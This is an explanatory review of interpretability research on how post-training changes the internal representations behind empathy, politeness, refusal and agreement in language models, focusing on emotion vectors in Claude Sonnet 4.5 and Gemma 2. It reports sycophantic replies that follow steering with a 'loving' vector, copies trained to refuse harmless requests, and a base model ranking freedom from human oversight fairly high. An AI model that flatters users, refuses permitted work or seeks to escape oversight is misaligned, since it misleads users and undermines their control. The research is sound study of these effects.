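# How post-training changes where language models compute empathy, politeness, refusal and agreement

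## What post-training is and what it would mean for a computation to move

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers turn such a network into an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces the base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, on much less data, until it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. The result is the tuned model. It has the same architecture as the base model, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) start out as the base model's weights, so researchers can compare the two models part by part.

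Much of what users notice about an assistant is whether it consoles, thanks, agrees with or refuses them. A base model can write all of these responses because its training text includes examples such as condolence letters and curt rejections, but a post-trained model produces them by default. Post-training might create this difference by building a new computation, moving an existing one to another part of the network, strengthening it in place, or changing how it connects to the output. Each possibility requires a different kind of evidence.

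### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and a tuned model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

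Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example dialogues and train the network to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but they mask the prompt so that only errors on the assistant's words count. The network therefore learns to write answers and not user questions.

Preference training follows. People, or other models acting as graders, compare two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first turn these comparisons into a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score r for an answer. They fit it so that

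P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant so as to maximize

average reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model),

where the KL term measures how far the output probabilities have drifted from those of the model that entered this stage, and β sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. It needs no reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out, no freshly generated answers during training. The drift penalty in RLHF restrains what the model writes. It puts no direct limit on the internals, and two models with similar outputs may still compute them differently.

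Many recipes end with a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage: 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, about 2.2 million examples in the last supervised stage and about 260,000 preference pairs.

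Lambert credits SFT with the question-and-answer format and RLHF with the warm, engaging manner. For example, when a user panics about a presentation, one reply tells the user to stop overthinking it, while another acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. Preference training can favor the second reply because it compares whole answers, whereas SFT only raises the probability of each next word in one given answer. Consistent with this, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user's claim) more than doubled at the DPO stage in OLMo 3 7B. But Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, followed several open models through their training stages on a different task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, and in most cases the change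 was complete after SFT.

All of these stages feed text to the network through a chat template. The template assigns each message a role (system, user or assistant) and wraps it in template tokens that mark where the turn begins and ends. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the tuned model continues from there. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and holds instructions from whoever deploys the model. Lambert's example is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. A system prompt does not change the weights, and it affects the reply only as extra text that later tokens can draw on.

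Template tokens complicate every comparison of base and tuned models, because a base model rarely or never sees them during pretraining. If researchers run the tuned model with its template and the base model on plain text, they change the model and the prompt at once. Laubrock therefore gave both models the same plain prompt. Even then, placing the question before the text shifted the measured effect of post-training by about 70% of that effect's average size.

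### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 32 layers and around 4,000 numbers per token. Write h(l, i) for the state at layer l and token position i. Each layer adds to the state it receives:

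h(l, i) = h(l − 1, i) + attention(l, i) + feed-forward(l, i).

Each layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. Layer 20 can still use what layer 5 added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

Attention is the only part that carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for the current position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies into the current position. Feed-forward blocks (MLPs) work on one position at a time and transform what attention has gathered there. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token, appends the chosen token and repeats the process.

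The computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so a token's keys and values stay valid for the rest of the conversation. Software stores them in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swap this cache between two models. Because past tokens influence a new token only through their keys and values, this swaps the models' entire processing of the prompt.

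Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the network's encoding of a user's distressed message cannot depend on anything after it, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. To produce a consoling reply, positions after the message must use attention to retrieve information about the distress from the user's words. Post-training can change how the network encodes the message, what information the later positions retrieve, or how they process it afterwards.

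### Reading and changing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a message is polite, from the model's state at one layer and position. Researchers train it on labeled texts and test it on others.

A still simpler method yields a direction. Take a set A of texts with the property and a set B without it, average the states over each set at the same layer, and subtract:

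v = (1/|A|) Σ h(a) − (1/|B|) Σ h(b),

where the sums run over the texts a in A and b in B. This is the difference-of-means direction. Projecting a new state onto v, which means taking the dot product h · v after scaling v to length 1, gives a score for how much of the property the state carries.

To steer a model, researchers replace h with h + αv during the forward pass and look at how the output changes. They use a positive α to add the property and a negative α to remove it. A large enough change to h in almost any direction disturbs the network, so steering experiments need controls. Laubrock compared each direction with 100 control directions, half random and half computed from arbitrary splits of the same texts.

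Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal states with the corresponding state from another run. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used three runs per test. They recorded every state while the model judged the true statement "The city of Paris is in France", did the same for the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France", and then ran the false statement again with a single state copied from the true one. If the answer shifts toward "true", that layer and position carry information that matters for the judgment. Repeating the swap at every layer and position gives a map of the computation, which can be made for both a base model and its post-trained version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two maps of factual judgments correlated at 0.97 or higher, so post-training had left this computation in nearly the same layers and positions.

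Researchers can also take the donor state from the other model. Du and colleagues found that states from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model had kept the old representations of facts and acquired additional ones in the same places, which the correlation between the two models' maps would not have revealed on its own.

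### Why a readable property may go unused

A successful probe shows that a state contains the information, but not that later parts of the network use it. An attention head or feed-forward block multiplies the state by its own weights, so it responds to some directions and ignores others. If politeness varies along v and the next block responds only to a perpendicular direction w, the probe separates polite from rude messages perfectly even though the block's output is the same for both.

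A state's position can also prevent it from affecting the reply. After the last layer, the model produces the next word from the state at the final position only, and no attention layers remain to carry information there from earlier tokens. The state at a token in the middle of the prompt therefore has no further influence on the reply, though a probe can often still detect the user's mood from it.

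Some properties are also so evident from the words themselves that a probe can detect them anywhere in the network. Laubrock measured how well probes could tell human-written from AI-written chat messages, using the sensitivity index d′, which is 0 at chance. Probes two thirds of the way up the network reached a median of 1.35, while a probe on the raw word vectors, before any layer had run, reached 1.48. Good decoding deep in the network is therefore little evidence here of what the layers had computed.

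The clearest gap in that study between probe results and model answers was on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base models of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe separated true from false negated statements without error. The models' answers were much less accurate, with a d′ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, where a perfect score was 4.54. After SFT, the answers rose to 3.36 and 4.54, while the probes still made no errors. A researcher who used only probes would have concluded that post-training changed nothing, while one who looked only at answers might have concluded that it taught both models about negation.

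Interventions also have limits. Steering can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use for that property. Patching shows where a difference between two models sits at a given layer, but not which earlier computation produced it. Laubrock bases the claim that the readout changed on patching and on swapping whole layers between models, and treats the probes as evidence about what information is available.

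### Relocation, re-weighting and readout

A computation relocates if post-training changes its direction, layer, token position or component. The four can occur separately.

A change of direction means that the model now represents the concept along a different vector in the same space. Du and colleagues found that the direction for truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B stayed nearly the same after post-training, while the direction for refusal did not.

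A change of layer means that the computation happens at a different depth in the network. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models settle on their next-token predictions later in the forward pass than their base models do. Depth is easy to misjudge, however, because a change that shows up in late layers may work only with input from early layers that have also changed. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) found this dependence in several instruction-following models.

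When a computation moves to a different token position, different tokens carry the information. Loos and Eberle trained copies of chat models to refuse harmless requests. When an unmodified model generated its answer using such a copy's KV cache, it largely adopted the copy's refusals. Most of the effect came from a few positions, including the template tokens.

A computation changes component when different attention heads or feed-forward blocks perform it after post-training. *The Convergence Gap* identifies late feed-forward blocks as having the strongest effect, among the components tested, on the delay it describes. This links a change to a component, but showing that the computation moved would also require evidence that different components performed it in the base model.

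Re-weighting changes only how strongly the network activates or uses the representation, and leaves all four in place. In a changed readout, the represented property stays the same, but the later computation that turns it into an answer changes, as with the negated statements in Apertus.

A two-dimensional example shows how the cases differ. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, and the base model's direction for empathy is v = (1, 0). On a distressed message, the base model's state is (0.2, 0.5) and the tuned model's is (0.6, 0.5). The projection onto v rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while the other coordinate stays the same. If researchers refit the direction in the tuned model and get (1, 0) again, the change is re-weighting, because the representation is the same but three times as active.

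Suppose the refit gives u = (0.6, 0.8) instead. This vector also has length 1, and its cosine with v is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the direction has rotated by about 53 degrees. Suppose also that neutral messages average (0, 0.5) in both models, while empathic messages average (1, 0.5) in the base model and (0.6, 1.3) in the tuned one. The two averages are exactly one unit apart in each model, so the tuned model separates the groups as well as the base model does. But the gap along v is only 0.6 in the tuned model, so a researcher who reused the base model's probe without refitting it could mistake the rotation for a 40% weakening of empathy.

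Tuning can change the readout while leaving the base model's averages at (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). If the block that reads these averages does so along w = (0, 1), both groups score 0.5 and the reply cannot depend on the difference between them. If tuning changes w to (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, although no state before this block has changed. With w = (−1, 0), the scores would be 0 and −1, which reverses the order.

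These distinctions are harder to draw in real networks. A cosine of 0.6 between two directions in thousands of dimensions has no fixed meaning, because a direction refitted in the same model on other texts will not match perfectly either. Unrelated directions can also have a higher cosine than expected. In one comparison inside a fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, Laubrock needed a cosine above .43 to beat 95% of random directions. Whether a change is in the representation or the readout also depends on the layer. If tuning changes how the block at layer 20 reads its input, layer 21 receives a different state, and a probe there will detect a changed representation. A claim that post-training altered only the readout is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

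### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training changes little of substance predates most of these measurements. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from community forums and 250 written by hand, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to answers from a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

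The result for refusal was weaker. Thirteen of the training examples fully or partly declined a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 queries and checked at each token what the base model would have written after the same words. The base model's top choice was the same token in 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three in 92.2%. The disagreements clustered early in the answer and on words like "Thank", "glad", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Without changing the weights, they then gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. With these prompts, strong base models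 matched or outperformed some tuned ones.

The percentages somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis. At every step the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words, so agreement late in an answer partly measures how well the base model continues text that already sounds like an assistant. The few tokens on which the models differ are also the ones that matter for the stance toward the user, because they express thanks, apologies and refusals. A count of matching words doesn't show whether a large or a small internal change produced them.

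Critics have mostly attacked the hypothesis's claim about capabilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong for current practice, since reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated a superficial part of what alignment adds and gave base models only that part, which was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language but left a gap on mathematics and factual questions. These objections leave the hypothesis most plausible for manner and refusal, so evidence that post-training relocates the computation for politeness would count against it more than another gain in mathematics.

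The superficial alignment hypothesis needs some interpretation before it predicts anything about internals, because neither founding paper looked inside a network and, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes, "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" were never precisely defined. In Laubrock's version, post-training should leave representations largely intact and change how the network reads them out into an answer. Re-weighting and changed readouts should then be common, since choosing among manners of speaking the model already has requires little else. Directions should change little, so a politeness direction refitted in the tuned model should lie close to the base model's, and steering with the base model's direction should still work. The same heads and feed-forward blocks should carry out the computation at the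 same depth, and any layers that change should be the late ones that turn a representation into words.

It is less clear whether a change in token position counts against the hypothesis. Template tokens have no settled role in a base model, so a tuned behavior that depends on them has literally moved. But a defender of the hypothesis could fairly say that a template token that switches on an existing way of responding is selecting a format. A change in how the network encodes the user's own words, before it reaches any template token or instruction, would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

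## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

If post-training mainly selects among ways of responding that the base model already has, a tuned assistant's sympathy should draw on representations of emotion learned in pretraining. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that made the model, so they could also run the base model, which is not public. They asked which emotion concepts are active inside the model and whether these change what it writes, without claiming that Claude feels anything.

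### From stories to vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "calm" to "brooding" and "spiteful". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion, which made 205,200 stories in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a "nervous" story describes a player wiping sweaty palms outside the coach's office.

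They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within each story they averaged the states from the 50th token onward, since by then the emotion should be apparent. Write m(e) for the average over all stories about emotion e, and m for the average over all 171 emotions. The raw vector for e is

v(e) = m(e) − m.

This is a difference of means, with the other emotions as the comparison. The "loving" vector therefore represents how loving stories differ from the average emotional story, rather than from unemotional text.

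The raw vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on deliberately unemotional dialogues and computed the principal components of its states, which are the perpendicular directions along which those states vary most. They kept the top components p(1), …, p(k), enough to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

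v′(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e) · p(j)) p(j).

The reasoning is that a direction along which unemotional text varies a lot probably doesn't encode emotion. The main findings also held with the raw vectors. For most analyses, the researchers used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and they scored a state by its cosine similarity with each vector.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the method to an open model. Hollowell had to regenerate the stories and neutral dialogues because Anthropic had not released them or the code. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method, but they cannot check the numbers for Claude.

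It is also unclear whether the vectors capture abstract concepts of emotion. A story about desperation may mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, all of which tend to appear near the word "desperate" in ordinary text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, can be used to distinguish the emotions of such stories. Directions fitted to the stories scored only 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUC than the vectors of the emotion words alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sorting stories correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model has such concepts.

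Two other tests are more convincing. In one, a cheerful user says a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. Word associations can hardly explain this, since the prompts differ by only one digit. In the other test, they steered the model with an emotion vector while it completed "He feels", and the matching emotion word became more probable.

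### The colon before the reply

The prompts in this study label the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", with a colon after each label. The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the reply and serves the same function as template tokens in a full chat format.

Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the emotion vectors at this colon on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as messages about a daughter's first steps, the death of a dog and an ongoing break-in. The expected vectors were active for each message, and the "loving" vector was active for all 12. But in most of these messages, the user's emotion would also suit the reply, so an active "sad" vector could represent either the user's emotion or the reply's.

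The researchers therefore wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. One user is nervous about AI, another complains that the last answer was useless, and a third has put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers compared the emotion vectors' values at the punctuation ending the user's message with their values at the colon after "Assistant", and found a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" vector was higher at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user seemed to feel.

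Next they let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vector values over those tokens. Values at the colon correlated with these averages at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. At the colon, then, the model's state reflects the tone of the coming reply more than the mood of the user's message. But the sample was only eight messages, and values at the colon should correlate somewhat better anyway because the colon comes right before the reply.

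### Present speaker and other speaker

Empathy requires a model to distinguish the user's emotion from the emotion of its own reply. To see how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI, assigning each speaker a random emotion. They then computed separate vectors for the human's emotion and the AI's emotion, on the human's turns and on the AI's turns, which gave four sets of vectors.

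The vectors for the human's emotion on the human's turns were nearly the same as those for the AI's emotion on the AI's turns. The two remaining sets, which capture the emotion of whoever is not speaking, also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker (their cosine was close to zero). The pattern held when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model thus has one direction for "the current speaker is afraid" and another for "the other speaker is afraid", and neither is specific to the user or the assistant.

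The researchers gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and steered it with either a present-speaker or an other-speaker vector. With the present-speaker vector for fear, the model wrote that it did not know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for fear, it told the user, "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of about 0.33 to 0.36. These similarities are consistent with the steering results, but they are weak evidence.

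So the network already connects a user's emotion to a suitable response. Because this connection also holds for arbitrary characters, the researchers infer that it probably comes from pretraining on stories and conversations. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they tested these vectors only in the post-trained model. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the dialogues, and it may have included fitting reactions despite the random assignment.

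On the 12 emotional messages, the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors agreed well on average (R² = 0.66), but much less for "loving" and "calm". The stories used to build the "loving" vector are about partners, children and pets, so it may measure something slightly different from an assistant's warmth toward a stranger.

The researchers also looked for a vector that would track a character's mood at every token, even where the mood wasn't relevant. The best candidate did well on the dialogues used to find it, but on ordinary documents it responded to text with little emotional content. An assistant's steady manner may therefore come from attention, which can retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier tokens as needed.

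Whether researchers find signs of anger in Claude's replies can depend on which vector they measure. The "angry" vector was active while Claude reasoned about a request to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game of chance, and it became somewhat less active as the refusal began. When users called Claude useless or stupid, this vector stayed low and the replies were calm. But a separate vector, computed from dialogues in which a character hides anger, became active in those replies.

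### What changed after post-training

To compare the base model with the post-trained one, Sofroniew and colleagues ran both on a set of emotionally charged or psychologically difficult messages to an AI, with neutral questions as a control. They measured all 171 emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant".

The base model's values for the 171 emotions correlated with the tuned model's at r = 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the challenging ones. The researchers then subtracted the base model's value for each emotion from the tuned model's. The resulting shifts on the neutral questions correlated with those on the challenging questions at r = 0.90, although the shifts were somewhat larger on the challenging questions.

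A simple model shows what the last figure suggests. Suppose post-training added the same vector d to the state at the colon on every prompt. The score for emotion e would then change by roughly

d · v′(e) / |h|,

where v′(e) has length 1 and |h| is the length of the state. This amount hardly depends on what the user wrote. A correlation of 0.90 comes close to that case. It suggests that post-training mostly changed the assistant's default manner and did comparatively little to how that manner varies with the user's situation.

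The table gives the average values over all prompts for some of the emotions that moved most and for those closest to warmth.

| Emotion vector | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
| vulnerable | 0.0094 | 0.0382 | +0.0288 |
| empathetic | 0.0348 | 0.0495 | +0.0147 |
| sympathetic | 0.0322 | 0.0426 | +0.0104 |
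| loving | 0.0276 | 0.0333 | +0.0057 |
| kind | 0.0229 | 0.0245 | +0.0016 |
| happy | 0.0113 | −0.0063 | −0.0176 |
| obstinate | 0.0187 | −0.0066 | −0.0253 |
| enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

"Brooding" rose the most of any emotion, and "spiteful" fell the most. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift toward less pleasant (lower-valence) and less intense (lower-arousal) emotions. They suggest that training may have pushed Claude away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

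The warm emotions changed little, which makes them more informative about the model's stance toward the user. "Empathetic" had the highest value of all 171 vectors both before and after post-training, and "loving" rose only a seventh as much as "brooding". At least along these vectors, the base model was already in a caring state at the Assistant colon, and post-training removed much of the exuberance and stubbornness that accompanied it.

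However, this base model's warmth may come partly from pretraining text about AI assistants. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring its models, it answered that it was an AI assistant made to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", so it had evidently learned about such assistants before post-training. A base model trained before chatbots became common might show less warmth at the same colon.

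The shifts also grew from the early to the mid-late layers, and the profile of shifts in the early layers was largely unrelated to the profile in later ones. The researchers expected larger changes in later layers because those layers reflect the tone of the planned reply. The pattern also fits the prediction that post-training mostly alters the steps that turn a representation into words, but it does not show which components are responsible.

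### The isolated user and the flatterer

In one example prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens. Their family objects, and the user asks the AI to promise not to side with the family. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active both before and after post-training. Post-training increased the activation of vectors for withdrawn, low-energy states such as "listless", "droopy" and "sullen", and decreased the activation of "smug", "jealous" and "delighted".

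The base model replied that it was honored by the user's trust. It expressed concern about the isolation, but ended by proposing ways to feel better understood while "maintaining our special connection". The tuned model first warned that the user might not like the answer, then called the isolation a warning sign it could not ignore. Both replies show care and disagree with the user, but the tuned model's reply leaves out the flattery.

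In the second prompt, a user calls the AI the wisest they have ever met and "basically perfect", and asks how it takes this. Activation of the "jubilant", "exuberant" and "ecstatic" vectors fell after post-training, while activation of the "brooding", "sullen" and "gloomy" vectors rose. The base model said it was flattered but not perfect. The tuned model called the praise inaccurate and said it made it "a bit uncomfortable".

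The study shows one reply per model for each prompt, and the researchers say only that changes in the vectors coincide with changes in wording. To test whether a vector can cause such a change, they had to steer the model with it.

### Steering toward and away from "loving"

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the tuned model on conversations written to invite sycophancy, in which users make improbable claims. They scored the replies for sycophancy and harshness. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector raised sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three lowered sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

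One user in these conversations believes that their paintings foretell the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explained why coincidences are memorable, proposed a dated and witnessed test, and acknowledged that the fear was real. With the "loving" vector added, it spoke of the user's "gift" and recommended painting scenes of healing and hope. With the vector subtracted, it made much the same arguments as it did without steering, but more bluntly and without mentioning the fear.

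One vector therefore changes both warmth and agreement in Claude. Post-training raised "loving", but this doesn't show that it made Claude more sycophantic, because the increase was small. The painting example used a steering strength of 0.1, which means adding a vector a tenth as long as a typical state. This raises the cosine with "loving" by roughly 0.1, about 18 times as much as post-training did. Post-training also lowered "happy" by about three times as much as it raised "loving", which should make replies less sycophantic and somewhat harsher. That would fit the blunter answers to the isolated user and the flatterer.

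### What the fixed vectors cannot show

For all of these comparisons, the researchers computed one set of vectors from the tuned model and applied it unchanged to the base model. They say they assumed "that emotion vectors retain their meaning across post-training", and, as Hollowell notes, they did not measure whether the directions had changed.

The assumption matters because, without refitting, a rotated direction can look like a change in strength. A 45-degree rotation would be enough to explain the whole rise in "empathetic". The tuned model's vector would then detect only about 70% of an equally strong representation in the base model, and the base model's 0.0348 is 70% of the tuned model's 0.0495. A rotation less easily explains why "brooding" went from negative to positive, but it might still account for part of that change.

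The best evidence that the directions are stable comes from an experiment on preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to rate each activity. They measured how strongly each emotion vector's activation correlated with the ratings, then steered with the vectors and measured how far the ratings moved. These two measurements correlated at r = 0.85 in the post-trained model and, with the same vectors, at 0.87 in the base model. The vectors would be unlikely to work so well in the base model if they meant something else there.

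This rules out a complete replacement of the emotion directions, but not a moderate rotation. A vector 45 degrees off still has about 70% of its length along the correct direction, so it would steer the model, but less efficiently. The link between a vector and the model's preferences also depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76). The result could therefore hold even if post-training preserved only the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant and shifted finer differences, such as the one between "empathetic" and "happy".

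The same experiment hints that post-training changed how the model uses its emotion vectors. The two models had similar preferences except on unsafe or misaligned activities, which the tuned model liked much less. "Be free from human oversight and monitoring" ranked 23rd of the 64 activities for the base model and 55th for the tuned one. The "hostile" vector was about equally active on those words in both models, at 0.012 and 0.011. The "blissful" vector fell by about 0.006, but it fell by the same amount on "translate text between different languages", which the tuned model did not come to dislike. Something other than a change in these two vectors must have lowered the oversight activity's ranking, perhaps a later step that weighs the same emotions differently or a separate representation of harm or refusal.

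Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), states without qualification that the vectors are "inherited from pretraining" and that post-training shapes how they activate. The full paper calls the representations "likely to be largely inherited", and this more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The measurements are what re-weighting would produce, and the steering results make re-weighting the most natural reading, but the design could not have detected a modest change in the vectors' direction. It also could not have detected a move to another token position, because the study compared emotional profiles only at the colon and did not compare the two models' attention heads or feed-forward blocks.

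Computing the vectors separately in each model and measuring the angle between them would show whether their directions differ. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, proposes such a test on an open model available in both base and tuned form. Open models are also needed to find out whether Claude's gloomier manner is typical of post-training or specific to Anthropic's method. Hollowell ran a similar fixed-vector comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models and found shifts that were at most weakly related to Claude's.

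## Emotion representations in open models before and after tuning

With open models, researchers can compute emotion vectors separately in a base model and its tuned version, which the Claude study did not do. Hollowell (October 2026) reports these vectors for the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 in all three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters).

Hollowell ran the same 205,200 stories through all six models as plain text, without a chat template. He extracted 171 emotion vectors from each model with the Claude method, again about two thirds of the way through the network, and compared them with one another. In every model, the vectors vary most along a direction that tracks valence (pleasantness) and second most along one that tracks arousal (intensity). Hollowell scored these two axes by correlating the emotions' positions on them with ratings that people gave 45 of the same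 emotion words in a 1977 study.

| Gemma 2 size | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Averaged over the three sizes, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. Hollowell had predicted that both would rise. Both changes count as null because they are smaller than the 0.15 threshold Hollowell set before extracting vectors from the five models new to the project.

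### Why a change below the floor can be real

The floor comes from the sampling error of a correlation. After Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r), a correlation over n items has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), so the difference between two independent correlations over 45 emotions has a standard error of √(2/42), or about 0.22. Near r = 0.6, this is about 0.14 in r, which Hollowell rounded up to 0.15.

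But Hollowell scored the base and tuned models on the same 45 words against the same ratings, so the two correlations are not independent. If people rated one word oddly, both correlations drop and most of the error cancels in the difference. To allow for this, Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 2,000 times and applied each draw to every model. The 95% interval for the difference ran from +0.030 to +0.091 for valence and from −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal, so neither includes zero. By this estimate, the floor was 6 to 15 times stricter than it needed to be. The resampling was not preregistered, so the official result is still null, but a small, consistent change describes the data better than no change.

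The size of the arousal change is less certain than its direction. The 2B base model scores 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Hollowell's figures imply that the drop with tuning would be about 0.20 at layer 18, instead of 0.14. With other sets of human ratings, the average drop across all three model sizes is smaller, between 0.04 and 0.08.

Hollowell also compared the models' full tables of cosine similarities between every pair of emotions. Tables from different models agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. Two resampled versions of the same model nearly always agreed at 0.998 or better, so the differences between models are also real but small. The base and tuned versions of one size were no more alike than models of different sizes, contrary to another of Hollowell's predictions.

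In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong reports that RLHF left the geometry of emotion essentially unchanged in five families, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the set, which seems to have acquired most of its emotion geometry in post-training. Jeong infers that post-training should change small, immature models a lot and mature ones little, but this inference is based on only one immature model.

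### What a stable geometry leaves open

None of these measures would detect a rotation that all emotions share. Suppose tuning turned every emotion vector by the same rotation R. Then for any two emotions a and b,

(R v(a)) · (R v(b)) = v(a) · v(b),

and the table of similarities would not change at all, even though the base model's direction for "loving" might now point well away from the tuned model's.

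The arrangement of emotion vectors can stay stable while their directions shift. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors from two tuned open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Gemma 4, the overall arrangement of emotions stayed broadly similar across all layers, but the valence directions of neighboring layers had cosines of at most about 0.55. Some of this difference between layers is probably noise, since each of the two story collections had only nine stories per emotion. Hollowell's published analysis does not include the angle between a base model's emotion vectors and those of its tuned version, but it would be easy to compute, because the two models share the same coordinates and Hollowell has released the vectors for all six Gemma 2 models.

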